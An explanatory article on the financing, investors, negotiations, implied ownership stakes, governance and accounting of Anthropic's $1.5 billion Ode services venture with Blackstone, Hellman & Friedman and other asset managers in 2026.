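# Financing and ownership of Anthropic's $1.5 billion AI services venture of May 2026

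## Asset managers and the kinds of stake they buy

On 4 May 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the AI model Claude, announced a new company with three investment firms: Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. The venture, which took the name Ode with Anthropic in July, is reportedly backed by $1.5 billion. It sends engineers into mid-sized businesses to find where Claude would be useful and build the software needed to use it there. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026) gives the example of a network of physician practices whose clinicians lose hours each day to documentation and medical coding. Five other investors joined the founders: General Atlantic, Leonard Green, Apollo, GIC and Sequoia. The venture is a standalone company, so a share in it is a claim on the services business, not on Anthropic.

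### The eight outside investors

Anthropic called the five later names "alternative asset managers". The term covers firms that invest clients' money in assets other than listed shares and bonds, such as private companies, private loans or property. These firms measure their size by assets under management, which are mostly their clients' money.

Blackstone, the largest of them in the world, managed $1.37 trillion at the end of September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Blackstone Q3 Net Income Rises; Total AUM Up 10%* (2026). Hellman & Friedman is a private equity firm, which means it buys companies, usually to improve and resell them. It makes a small number of large investments. It has invested in a little over 100 companies since 1984 and managed more than $115 billion at the end of 2025.

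Goldman Sachs is a bank with a large asset management business, whose alternatives arm has over $625 billion. In the press release from Anthropic and its partners, Marc Nachmann, Goldman's head of asset and wealth management, called the venture "a compelling investment opportunity for our clients". This suggests that the money is from clients and not the bank itself. Goldman's rank in the group is less clear. It was a founding partner in May, but Hellman & Friedman's July announcement of the company's new name (2026) listed it among the wider investors and did not explain the change.

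General Atlantic is a growth equity firm, which means it buys stakes, often minority ones, in companies that are already growing fast. In a filing under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, FARA (2026), it said it managed about $126 billion at the end of 2025. Leonard Green & Partners is a private equity firm in Los Angeles that manages more than $85 billion, according to *Jonathan D. Sokoloff*, the Milken Institute's profile of one of the firm's managing partners.

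Apollo Global Management had $1,047 billion under management in mid-2026, though much of its business is lending and retirement insurance. For the second quarter, Apollo (2026) reported earnings of $785 million from fees and $877 million from the spread between what its insurance business earns on investments and what it owes policyholders.

The last two, GIC and Sequoia Capital, fit the label "asset manager" loosely. GIC is a sovereign wealth fund, meaning it invests a state's savings, in this case Singapore's foreign reserves. It holds listed shares, government bonds and private companies, and does not publish the total value of its assets. Sequoia Capital is a venture capital firm, which buys minority stakes in young companies, expecting many to disappoint and a few to grow enormously. Fortune (2025) put Sequoia's assets at more than $50 billion.

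### How a private fund works

A firm like Hellman & Friedman does most of its buying through funds. Limited partners supply nearly all the money, and the manager decides what to buy and when to sell. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, explains in *Private Equity Funds* that the limited partners are typically pension funds, insurers, university endowments and rich individuals. Someone with a pension may therefore indirectly own a small part of a private equity fund.

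Limited partners promise a fixed sum at the start, and the manager calls for it in installments as it finds investments. In a speech on enforcement, an SEC official warned that returns might take ten years or more and that investors would find it extremely difficult to withdraw in the meantime.

The manager earns an annual fee, commonly around 2% of the fund, and a share of the profit, commonly 20%, which the industry calls carried interest. Suppose a $1 billion fund buys several companies and sells them all five years later for $2 billion. Leaving the annual fee aside, the money goes out in a set order:

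1. The limited partners get their $1 billion back.
2. They receive a minimum return on it, often 8% a year, which comes to about $469 million over five years.
3. The manager takes everything until it has 20% of the profit paid out so far, or about $117 million.
4. The two sides split the remaining $414 million or so, with 80% going to the limited partners and 20% to the manager.

The limited partners receive $800 million of the profit and the manager receives $200 million. If the same sale had taken ten years, the minimum return would have been about $1.16 billion, more than the whole profit, so the manager would have earned no carried interest. The manager collects the 2% fee, $20 million a year, in either case.

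So both sides need a sale, because a rise in value on paper doesn't provide cash for pensions and generally doesn't earn the manager carried interest. The usual buyers are a larger company in the same trade or another private equity firm, and the main alternative is a stock market listing. Leonard Green & Partners, for example, sold SRS to the retailer Home Depot for $18.25 billion, and in January 2026 it bought NEFCO from another private equity firm, Bertram Capital.

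A fund traditionally lasts ten years, with one or two years of extension. A fund that opened in 2024 would need to dispose of any shares in the venture by about 2036.

Managers cannot always sell companies before a fund's deadline. Higher interest rates made 2026 a poor year for sales. The Daily Upside's *Blackstone's Burgeoning AI Business and Inflows Spark a Rally* reported that Blackstone's net proceeds from private equity exits fell 49% in the third quarter, to $194 million, though its management expected a considerable recovery in the fourth. A manager that needs more time can move a company into a continuation fund, which is a new fund that the manager also runs, with a later deadline. Existing investors can usually choose between cash and a place in the new fund. Leonard Green has moved four of its own investments into such a fund, with $2.2 billion of commitments. In January 2026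 it also closed a programme of more than $3.6 billion that invests mainly in other managers' continuation funds.

### How long each investor can hold

GIC invests for one client, the Singapore state, so it has no outside limited partners expecting their money back by a certain year. It describes its approach as long-term in its copy of Anthropic's release. If the venture is still private and growing in 2036, GIC could keep its shares, while an ordinary buyout fund would have to look for a buyer, press for a listing or arrange a continuation fund.

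Sequoia's position has changed twice in five years. Venture funds also run for about ten years, and when one of their companies lists on the stock market, they commonly hand the shares to their limited partners. Roelof Botha, then a Sequoia partner, complained in Axios' *Scoop* (2021) that founders about to list would ask whether Sequoia was going to leave their boards and distribute its stock. Sequoia set up a permanent fund that year to avoid this. Botha argued in *The Sequoia Capital Fund* that the best companies do most of their growing after they list. The payments company Square, for example, was worth $2.9 billion when it listed in 2015 and over $117 billion six years later.

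Botha has since lost the top job, and his successors have dismantled the permanent fund, according to Realtid's *Sequoia halverar antalet partners*, a Swedish report of November 2026 that draws on the Financial Times. The Tribune's *Sequoia Capital restructures global operations, raises USD 10 billion in new funds* reports that Sequoia has also raised about $10 billion in new funds and told founders that it is focusing on selective venture investing. This suggests that Sequoia has moved back towards the usual cycle. It would probably want the venture to list or be sold within a decade or so, whereas GIC could be indifferent.

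The other six do not all face the same deadline either. General Atlantic's *Driving Global Growth* describes the firm as working outside traditional funding cycles, with wealthy families supplying most of its capital. Blackstone classes $562.3 billion of its $1.37 trillion as perpetual capital, meaning money in vehicles with no fixed end date. Each firm's deadline therefore depends heavily on which pool of money it used for the venture, but Anthropic and its partners named only the firms. Private equity funds do not register with the SEC or have to make regular public disclosures, so outsiders may never find out.

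### Common and preferred equity

Investors can buy different classes of share in the same company. When a company is sold, lenders are paid first, then holders of preferred equity, and finally holders of common equity, the ordinary form of ownership. Preferred equity often carries a promised minimum return, while common equity has no guaranteed return and no cap on gains.

A hypothetical company has no debts and two owners. One puts in $50 million for preferred equity, on terms that entitle it to its money back plus 10% a year and nothing more. The other puts in $50 million for common equity. A year later they sell the company.

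If the company sells for only $60 million, the preferred owner gets $55 million, earning its 10% return. The common owner gets the remaining $5 million, losing 90% of its investment. If both had held equal amounts of common equity, each would have received $30 million.

If the company sells for $300 million, the preferred owner still receives $55 million and the common owner receives $245 million, nearly five times its investment. The preferred owner gave up that gain in exchange for lower risk.

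Under actual deal terms, the contrast is often smaller. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares that they can convert into common ones, so in the second case the preferred owner would convert and receive half of the $300 million, the same as its partner. A preferred owner also gets its full promised return only if there is enough money to pay it. If the business had sold for $20 million, the preferred owner would have received $20 million, regardless of the return it was promised.

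### Valuation arithmetic

The share that an investment buys depends on what the investors agree the company is worth. The pre-money valuation is the company's agreed worth just before the new money goes in, and the post-money valuation is its worth just after. If investors put $4 billion into a company at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion, the post-money valuation is $14 billion and the new investors own 4/14 of it, about 29%. The earlier owners' combined share falls from 100% to about 71%, so someone who held 10% now holds about 7%.

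News reports often give a valuation without saying whether it is pre-money or post-money. If the $10 billion had been post-money, the same $4 billion would have bought a 40% stake.

A third figure, enterprise value, causes a similar problem because it includes a company's net debt as well as the value of its shares. Hub International, an insurance broker that Leonard Green has backed since 2023, announced a minority investment of about $1.6 billion in May 2025 at an enterprise valuation of $29 billion. Dividing the investment by that valuation gives 5.5%. But if a company has net debt, its shares are worth less than its enterprise value, so the same money buys a larger stake.

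A newly formed company may have no existing business to value. If every founder pays cash for the same class of share at the same price, each founder's stake is its percentage of the total cash paid in. This calculation no longer works if a founder receives shares for something other than cash, such as technology or staff time.

### What a minority stake gives

A minority stake is a holding of less than half of a company. It gives the holder a share of any dividends and of the proceeds if the company is sold, and usually votes as well. By itself, it does not let the holder appoint most of the board, dismiss the chief executive or decide when to sell the company. Even a holder of 49% can lose every ordinary vote to a holder of 51%.

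Investors who accept a minority stake try to make up for their lack of control by contract. They may ask for a board seat, regular accounts, the right to join any sale on the same terms as the majority, or a veto over decisions such as issuing new shares that would rank ahead of theirs. A minority owner with many vetoes can block many decisions, but it still cannot force the company to act.

The SEC describes the standard private equity strategy as taking a controlling interest in a company and engaging actively in its management. Leonard Green's stakes have been more varied. In November 2025 it agreed to buy 60% of the golf-entertainment business Topgolf. It took a minority stake in MedVet, a chain of animal hospitals, and agreed to share ownership of the packaging-film maker Charter Next Generation equally with another private equity firm, KKR.

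When several large investors own a company and none has half, any group of them with a majority of the votes can usually decide ordinary matters. With three equal owners, any two can outvote the third. A shareholders' agreement can change this by giving one owner extra board seats or requiring unanimity on a sale. Owners of private companies seldom publish these agreements.

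## The negotiations of March to May 2026

Anthropic and its partners first confirmed the venture when they announced it on 4 May 2026. Nearly all the public information about the previous two months comes from journalists citing unnamed people. The Information, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal broke most of the news, and other outlets' summaries do not always agree.

### The first reports

On 11 March The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic was in talks with private equity firms, including Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, to form a joint venture. The venture would sell Anthropic's technology to companies that the firms backed. The Information cited one person involved in the discussions and another briefed on them. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and neither Anthropic nor Blackstone immediately responded to its request for comment.

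The venture was modelled on Palantir, an American software company that sends its engineers to work inside customers' organisations. PE Insights' *Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman explore AI joint venture with Anthropic* described the structure as software combined with consulting. The consulting matters because a business that buys only a licence still has to work out where Claude would be useful. According to Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* (2026), some chief executives had already complained of losing time and money on failed AI experiments.

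Financial Express' *What is Ode with Anthropic?* credits Blackstone with a crucial role in conceiving the venture, after the firm noticed gaps in how its portfolio companies were using AI. Blackstone had first worked with consultancies and smaller specialist firms. The venture appealed to Anthropic as a fast way to reach businesses, since a deal with one private equity firm could give it access to all the companies that firm owned.

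The talks had begun several months before the first reports, according to Axios, and in mid-March the two sides had still not settled on a structure. Axios compared the plan to Avanade, which Microsoft and the consulting firm Accenture set up in 2000 to bring Microsoft's products into large businesses. Accenture eventually took control of Avanade, and Microsoft kept a minority stake.

### The Pentagon dispute

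The talks had already been interrupted when The Information published its story. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow Claude's use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The ban covered even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 3 March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the US typically reserves for companies from countries it views as adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic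 Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

This was awkward for a venture whose first customers would be portfolio companies. A large private equity firm may own businesses that supply the military or hope to, and those businesses could not use Claude at all under the broadest reading of the ban.

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, described pressure of this kind in a court declaration that The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduced. Over the weekend after the ban, a major investor in Anthropic told Rao that the Pentagon had contacted several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude. Those companies had become worried about whether they could keep using it. The published passages do not name the investor or mention the venture, so they do not establish that this pressure caused the interruption, though it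 is a plausible cause.

Customers outside the talks were also nervous. On 10 March a lawyer for Anthropic told a judge that more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about continuing to work with it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. Rao's team estimated that the government's actions could cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars if customers read the ban narrowly, and by several billion if many read it broadly.

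The dispute appears to have disrupted the talks only briefly. Reuters, summarising The Information, wrote that it had "temporarily affected" them. Mint's *Anthropic in talks with Blackstone, other PE firms*, covering the same story, added that the talks were back on track. If the disruption began with the ban of 27 February, it lasted less than two weeks. Neither article states who paused the talks or whether the terms changed as a result.

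The venture's backers went ahead in May without knowing how Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon would end. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction pausing the ban on 26 March. But the Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the injunction covered only one designation, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. Lin ruled in August that the designation before her was unlawful. In the separate appeals court case, Anthropic lost 2–1 and was still asking for a rehearing in October, according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

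### Common equity and the firms that declined

Reuters added the first financial details in mid-March. Its story, reprinted by LexisNexis as *OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say*, named three firms in talks with Anthropic: Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and the London private equity firm Permira. One person familiar with the matter said the firms would take a stake of about $1 billion, but warned that the figures could change.

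One source also told Reuters that Anthropic was offering common equity, which carries no promised return. OpenAI, which was courting a different group of firms for a rival venture, was offering preferred equity.

A week later Vinn and Hu, also of Reuters, reported again that Anthropic was not guaranteeing any return. They wrote that a joint venture might suit Anthropic because it could absorb some of the high initial cost of sending engineers to customers while Anthropic prepared to list on the stock market.

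Vinn and Hu found at least two private equity firms that had declined to join either Anthropic's or OpenAI's venture. One was Thoma Bravo, among the largest buyout firms that specialise in software. Its managing partner, Orlando Bravo, questioned how profitable the ventures would be in the long run and noted that many of the firm's companies were already deploying AI tools.

Other private equity investors doubted that a stake would get them much. Large firms could already deal directly with Anthropic and OpenAI without investing. These investors thought some firms were joining because their clients wanted to see a clearer AI strategy, and that any real gain would depend on board seats or other terms available only to lead partners.

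That objection applied less to Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, which were negotiating as leads, than to the firms that Vinn and Hu expected to join later with small stakes and no board seats. With common equity, those firms would rely on the venture's profits, or on any help it gave their portfolio companies, to justify the investment.

### The April plan

On 6 April the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic planned to put about $200 million into the venture. Summaries of the story differ on the rest of the funding.

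PYMNTS's *Anthropic Making $200 Million Bet on New Enterprise Arm* gave a total of $1 billion, including $200 million from Anthropic. Anthropic would then contribute 20% of the total, and outside investors would supply the other $800 million. Private Equity Wire's *Anthropic eyes $200m investment in AI venture for private equity portfolios* also included Anthropic's money in a fund of up to $1 billion.

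The Next Web's *Anthropic in talks to invest $200m in private equity venture* (2026) instead put the buyout firms' stakes alone at about $1 billion. If Anthropic's $200 million were added to that, the total would be about $1.2 billion, of which Anthropic would supply about 17%. A total of about $1 billion is more likely to be right, because two outlets reported it independently and The Next Web itself described the April plan in May as a venture of about $1 billion.

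The accounts also differ on Permira. PYMNTS and Private Equity Wire named Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and General Atlantic, but not Permira. The Next Web named Permira and left out General Atlantic. It may have carried over the three names from Reuters' March report, along with the $1 billion figure. But neither PYMNTS nor Private Equity Wire presented its list as complete, so Permira could have been in the talks.

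The parties had not yet agreed on final terms. The Next Web listed several open questions, including which firms would take part, how they would govern the venture, and whether Anthropic would keep control over prices and access when the venture deployed Claude.

### The May deal

On Sunday 3 May the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was close to completing a venture of about $1.5 billion. Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman would each invest roughly $300 million, and Goldman Sachs about $150 million. Reuters could not immediately verify the figures (Khushi 2026, *Anthropic nears $1.5 billion AI joint venture with Wall Street firms*). General Atlantic and other firms would supply the rest of the money, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Wall Street are building a $1.5bn pipeline into private equity*.

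The next day, Anthropic announced the venture in its own post, and Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and GIC each published a version of a joint press release. All four documents name the same eight outside investors, but none gives the total investment, any investor's contribution, a valuation or a class of share. Among the five later investors, General Atlantic comes first in Blackstone's version of the release and Apollo comes first in the other two, so the order doesn't indicate who invested most.

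The Information had earlier described sales to companies that the investment firms backed. In the joint release, Anthropic and its partners said the first customers would also include independent companies.

Anthropic said it wanted the venture because there were too few people to help businesses use AI. Nicholas Lin, its head of product for financial services, told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity*, 2026) that there was a large gap between what AI could do and the value businesses were getting from it. Anthropic already had a team helping customers close this gap, but the team could grow only so far. The venture would add capacity and develop templates that engineers could reuse across companies.

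The table compares the April plan, as PYMNTS and Private Equity Wire described it, with the May deal. The May amounts come from the Wall Street Journal, and the names come from the announcement.

| | April plan | May deal |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Up to $1 billion | About $1.5 billion |
| Anthropic's contribution | About $200 million | About $300 million |
| Anthropic's part of the total | About 20% | About 20% |
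| Outside investors named | Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, General Atlantic | Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, Goldman Sachs, General Atlantic, Leonard Green, Apollo, GIC, Sequoia |
| What the parties confirmed | Nothing | The names, but not the amounts |

The total and Anthropic's contribution both rose by half, so Anthropic was still supplying about a fifth of the money. The outside investors' contribution rose from about $800 million to about $1.2 billion. None of the reports explains why the venture grew, but the reason could be greater demand from investors, a more ambitious business plan or both.

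Goldman Sachs, the most prominent addition, was not named in the March and April reports of the talks but appeared in May as a founding partner, with no public explanation of when or why it joined. The addition of Leonard Green, Apollo, GIC and Sequoia is less surprising, because Vinn and Hu had reported in March that more firms were in talks and that many would probably take small stakes.

Permira probably did not invest in the venture. Reuters and Axios both named it in March as one of three firms in talks with Anthropic, alongside the two that became the venture's largest outside investors. But it does not appear in any version of the May announcement, or in the July one from Hellman & Friedman and its partners. The joint release introduces the later investors with the word "including", so there may be unnamed others, but it would be odd to leave out a firm that had been negotiating alongside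 Blackstone. Permira declined to comment in March, and no source explains its absence.

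## Who put in the $1.5 billion, and what share that implies

The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times reported the contributions to the venture, both citing unnamed people. The stakes and voting power calculated from those amounts are therefore estimates.

### The reported commitments

The two newspapers agree on the amounts from Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs.

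The figure for General Atlantic has less support than the others and seems to come from one newspaper's sources. Private Banker International, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that General Atlantic was due to provide $150 million, the same as Goldman. *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* (Small, 2026) repeated the Journal's four amounts and named General Atlantic without giving an amount for it. The $150 million figure doesn't conflict with the Journal's account, which left enough money unallocated to cover it.

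The last column of the table divides each commitment by the $1.5 billion total.

| Investor | Reported commitment | Newspaper | Implied stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $300 million | Both | 20% |
| Blackstone | About $300 million | Both | 20% |
| Hellman & Friedman | About $300 million | Both | 20% |
| Goldman Sachs | About $150 million | Both | 10% |
| General Atlantic | About $150 million | Financial Times | 10% |
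| Leonard Green, Apollo, GIC and Sequoia together | About $300 million, by subtraction | Neither | 20% |

The first four commitments add up to $1.05 billion. That leaves $450 million for the other five investors, an average of $90 million each. If General Atlantic did commit $150 million, the remaining four supplied $300 million, an average of $75 million each, though they could have split it very unevenly.

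The $300 million for the last four is the least certain number in the table, because it comes from subtracting five rounded figures from a rounded total. Private Banker International gives the total as "more than $1.5bn" in one sentence and roughly $1.5 billion in another. If the true total were $1.6 billion, the last four would have supplied $400 million, a third more. Anthropic's stake would fall only from 20% to just under 19%.

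Private Banker International also calls the money "capital commitments", which investors often pay in installments. Inc. Russia, relaying an article by the technology news site TechCrunch, wrote in July that the partners had pledged to invest about $1.5 billion. The venture may therefore have started with much less than $1.5 billion in cash.

### The venture's valuation

The parties announced no valuation. The day after the announcement, Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* reported, citing multiple sources, that the $1.5 billion was also the venture's "de facto valuation". It added that Anthropic was a minority shareholder on a par with lead investors such as Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman.

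If the venture was worth $1.5 billion after the investors put in $1.5 billion, its pre-money valuation was zero. This is normal for a new company with no customers or staff. It also means that Anthropic received no extra shares for its name or technology. Anthropic and Blackstone each paid $300 million for a fifth of the company.

If the investors had agreed that Anthropic's name and technology were worth $500 million to the venture, the post-money valuation would have been $2 billion. Anthropic would have held $800 million of that, or 40%, and Blackstone's $300 million would have bought 15%. Axios reported that the two were on a par, which rules out such an arrangement if its sources were right. Investors in OpenAI's rival venture, by contrast, accepted a pre-money valuation of $10 billion.

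Anthropic may still earn money from its technology through usage fees. The venture builds systems that run on Claude, and either the venture or its client has to pay Anthropic for that use. Anthropic does not have to share this revenue with the venture's other owners, so it needed free shares less than a founder whose only reward would be the venture's profit.

### What could change the stakes

The implied stakes assume, among other things, that every investor bought the same class of share at the same price. Reuters reported in March that Anthropic was offering common equity, which supports this assumption, but the terms could have changed before May. If some investors received preferred equity, they could own 20% of the shares but have a claim to more than 20% of the proceeds if the venture were sold at a low price.

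Another assumption is that every investor pays in full and in cash. Paying in installments would not by itself change the stakes. If the venture had called for half the money, Anthropic would have paid $150 million of $750 million, still 20%. The stakes would change if an investor failed to pay a later installment, or if Anthropic covered part of its contribution with engineers' time or free use of Claude.

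The table also leaves no shares for employees, which is probably unrealistic. New technology companies usually reserve some for staff, and Ode recruits people who could expect them. The company described many of its employees as former technical founders in the July announcement, which Investing News Network reproduced as *Anthropic, Blackstone, and Hellman & Friedman Introduce Ode with Anthropic* (2026).

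The owners of businesses that Ode bought might also have taken shares. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy* that Ode grew out of one acquisition, the engineering firm Fractional AI, and made another after its July launch. If staff held 10% of Ode and the sellers of acquired firms held 5%, the original investors would share the remaining 85% in the same proportions as before. Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman would each have 17%, and Goldman would have 8.5%.

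### Votes and control

No investor comes near a majority on these figures. If votes follow cash, the main combinations are:

| Investors voting together | Share of votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman | 40% | Lose if everyone else opposes them |
| Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs | 50% | Tie |
| Anthropic and the five later investors | 50% | Tie |
| Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman | 60% | Win |
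| All eight outside investors | 80% | Win |

Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman, the three outside founding partners, together account for half of the $1.5 billion in rounded commitments. With exactly half, they could block any ordinary decision but would need one more investor's support to pass one. The actual split is probably not exactly even, because the figures are rounded. If the three had put in $1 million more than everyone else combined, they would have a majority.

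The other owners can outvote Anthropic in any ordinary vote. If Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman both opposed it, Anthropic would need the support of Goldman, General Atlantic and more than half of the votes held by the remaining four investors to win. That could matter when the owners' interests differ. Anthropic gains whenever a client uses more Claude, while the other owners want Ode to make a profit, which could mean paying Anthropic less or using a cheaper model for some work.

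Anthropic also has influence beyond its shares. According to the joint release in Blackstone (2026), the venture has Anthropic's engineering and partnership resources "embedded directly within its team". Ode also carries Anthropic's name. If Anthropic could withdraw its engineers or its name, it would have far more bargaining power than a typical 20% shareholder. Whether it can depends on contracts that the parties have not published.

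The announcements do not explain how the owners govern the company either. The July release names Ode's chief executive, Chris Taylor, and its chief technology officer, Eddie Siegel, but no directors. The most important undisclosed terms are:

- **Board seats.** If Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman each appointed one director to a board of three, they would share control of the board, although together they own about 60%. A seat for Goldman or an independent director would change the balance.
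- **Vetoes.** Anthropic might have the right to stop a sale to a competitor such as OpenAI. The investors might have the right to approve the price that Ode pays for Claude.
- **Exit rights.** The private equity firms' funds may need to sell within about a decade. A right to force a sale would help them do so, while an option to buy the others' shares would let Anthropic take control later, as Accenture eventually did at Avanade.

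The implied stakes are a better guide to how the owners would divide a profit than to who runs Ode.

### How a company accounts for a 20% stake

The size of Anthropic's stake also affects how much of Ode appears in Anthropic's accounts. A company that controls another normally consolidates it, meaning it reports all of the other company's revenue, costs, assets and debts with its own. It separately shows the other owners' share of the profit or loss.

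A company that has significant influence over another company, but not control, normally uses the equity method. It first records its stake as a single asset at the price it paid. Each year it adds its share of the other company's profit to that asset, or subtracts its share of the loss, and reports the same amount as one line in its own results. Under US accounting rules, an owner with between 20% and 50% of the votes is presumed to have significant influence.

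If Ode had $200 million of revenue and $260 million of costs in a year, it would lose $60 million. The table shows how those results would affect Anthropic's accounts if it held a 20% stake, ignoring any sales between the two companies.

| | Equity method | Full consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Added to revenue | Nothing | $200 million |
| Added to costs | Nothing | $260 million |
| Loss from the stake, on its own line | $12 million | None |
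| Loss belonging to other owners | Does not appear | $48 million |
| Loss for Anthropic's own shareholders | $12 million | $12 million |

Anthropic's shareholders bear the same $12 million loss under either accounting method. But consolidation would make Anthropic look larger and less profitable, and would add the full $60 million to its operating loss. Under the equity method, the $12 million usually appears below the operating result, so analysts who focus on the operating result would not see it there.

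Under the equity method, Anthropic can also count Claude sales to Ode as revenue. If it consolidated Ode, the two would report as one company, so Anthropic would have to cancel out those sales and count what Ode's clients paid instead.

Anthropic would probably use the equity method for its stake in Ode. A stake of 17% or 18% would fall below the usual threshold, but board seats, shared staff and reliance on the owner's technology also count under the rules, and Ode has at least the last two. Anthropic could consolidate Ode even without a majority if contracts gave it the power to direct Ode's most important activities and exposed it to much of the gain or loss. That seems less likely because two other investors reportedly have equal stakes.

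Anthropic filed its prospectus, which describes the company to investors before a stock market listing, on 26 October 2026. Coverage of the filing barely mentioned the venture. In *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, Muppidi and Hirsch picked seven numbers from the filing, none of them about the venture. National Law Review (2026) compared the October filing with the 2 November amendment and focused on quarterly results, computing contracts and the details still missing.

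A $300 million investment is about 0.2% of the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of June. A company can normally group an asset that small with others on its balance sheet, even if it matters to the company's strategy.

### Could Anthropic have paid for the venture alone?

Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Its $300 million contribution was under 0.3% of the cash, and the entire $1.5 billion was about 1.3%. Muppidi and Hirsch reported that Anthropic earned more than $1 billion of interest in the first half of the year. At that rate, less than two months' interest would cover its contribution, and about nine months' would cover the full $1.5 billion.

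However, the June figure overstates what Anthropic had when it agreed the deal. On 28 May, more than three weeks after announcing the venture, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion from investors (Anthropic, 2026, list of related articles). Even if all of that money arrived before the end of June, subtracting it from the $112.4 billion would leave about $47 billion. Anthropic could still have afforded the venture's full $1.5 billion, which is roughly 3% of that.

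By November Anthropic also had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion was due in the year to September 2027. The $1.2 billion that outside investors committed to the venture would cover only about 1.7% of that year's bill, or roughly six days of it, although a company with obligations this large does have reason to save cash.

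Anthropic's stock market listing in November made the venture's cost even smaller by comparison. The company and its existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, most of which went to Anthropic.

When Anthropic announced the venture, its finance chief, Rao, said it would bring "additional operating capability" and money from leading asset managers. The money is useful to the venture, but Anthropic's finances suggest that a shortage of cash was not its main reason for giving up 80% of the ownership. More plausible reasons are reaching customers, adding engineers and keeping a business with many staff out of Anthropic's accounts.

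### Reaching the investors' companies

The joint release cited access to customers as an advantage of the deal, saying the venture would benefit from the investors' network of hundreds of companies. Anthropic was a party to that release, so customer access counts as one of its stated reasons, though its own announcement emphasized the shortage of engineers more.

A private equity firm can introduce a supplier to the chief executive of a company it controls and press for a decision. If one project works, the firm can recommend the same approach to its other companies. Anthropic would otherwise have to find and persuade each mid-sized business separately, which is expensive when each contract is fairly small.

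This does not fully explain why the investors needed shares. Anthropic could have paid them a fee for each introduction, or offered their companies a discount. And large firms could already deal with Anthropic directly, as sceptical investors pointed out in March.

Shares give the investors a longer-lasting reason to help than a one-time fee for an introduction would, because an owner gains if the client stays and buys more. Blackstone has $300 million at risk, so its senior managers also have a reason to find out why a project at one of its companies has stalled.

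The origin of the idea is further evidence. According to Inc. Russia, none of the outside firms Blackstone had tried could do high-quality work and also expand it across many companies. Blackstone, the first large customer, therefore wanted to own part of its supplier. Anthropic might have been able to finance the business alone, but Blackstone might not have made the same commitment to a business that Anthropic wholly owned.

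Access to customers helps explain why Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Leonard Green are investors, since they own many established businesses of the kind the venture wants to serve. It explains Sequoia's involvement less well, because Sequoia's companies are mostly young technology firms, which are less likely to need outside engineers to help them start using Claude. The venture may have welcomed Sequoia for other reasons, such as its contacts or an existing relationship with Anthropic.

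### Adding engineers

Anthropic most emphasized the shortage of people to do the work. Rao said that business demand for Claude was "significantly outpacing any single delivery model". Anthropic said in its announcement that consulting firms such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC already led this work for the world's largest companies. It said community banks, regional health systems and mid-sized manufacturers could also benefit from AI but lacked the staff to build and run advanced systems.

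Anthropic and Ode have since divided the work along similar lines. According to Inc. Russia, an Anthropic representative said the company's applied AI team would keep certain strategic projects while Ode took on the broader flow of business customers. Ode had 100 engineers by July.

This is a good reason to create a services company but a weaker reason to share ownership of it. Asset managers do not employ large numbers of AI engineers. Ode's first engineers came from Fractional AI and Anthropic, and Anthropic had enough money to buy a small engineering firm without help. Outside money has not removed the shortage either. In November, The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that private equity firms and AI companies were still working out how to hire enough engineers for their ventures.

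Separate ownership may have helped Anthropic's relations with its consulting partners. If Anthropic had built a large consulting division, Accenture and Deloitte might have worried that it would keep the best projects for itself. Ode instead became another member of the Claude Partner Network, Anthropic's programme for firms that help customers use Claude. Anthropic clearly had its existing partners in mind, since it repeated in its announcement that it would keep investing in those partnerships, but it did not say that it had chosen the structure to reassure them.

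### Keeping a labour-heavy business separate

Anthropic has not given accounting as a reason for the structure. That idea comes mainly from Vinn and Hu, who suggested that a joint venture could absorb some of the initial cost before Anthropic's listing.

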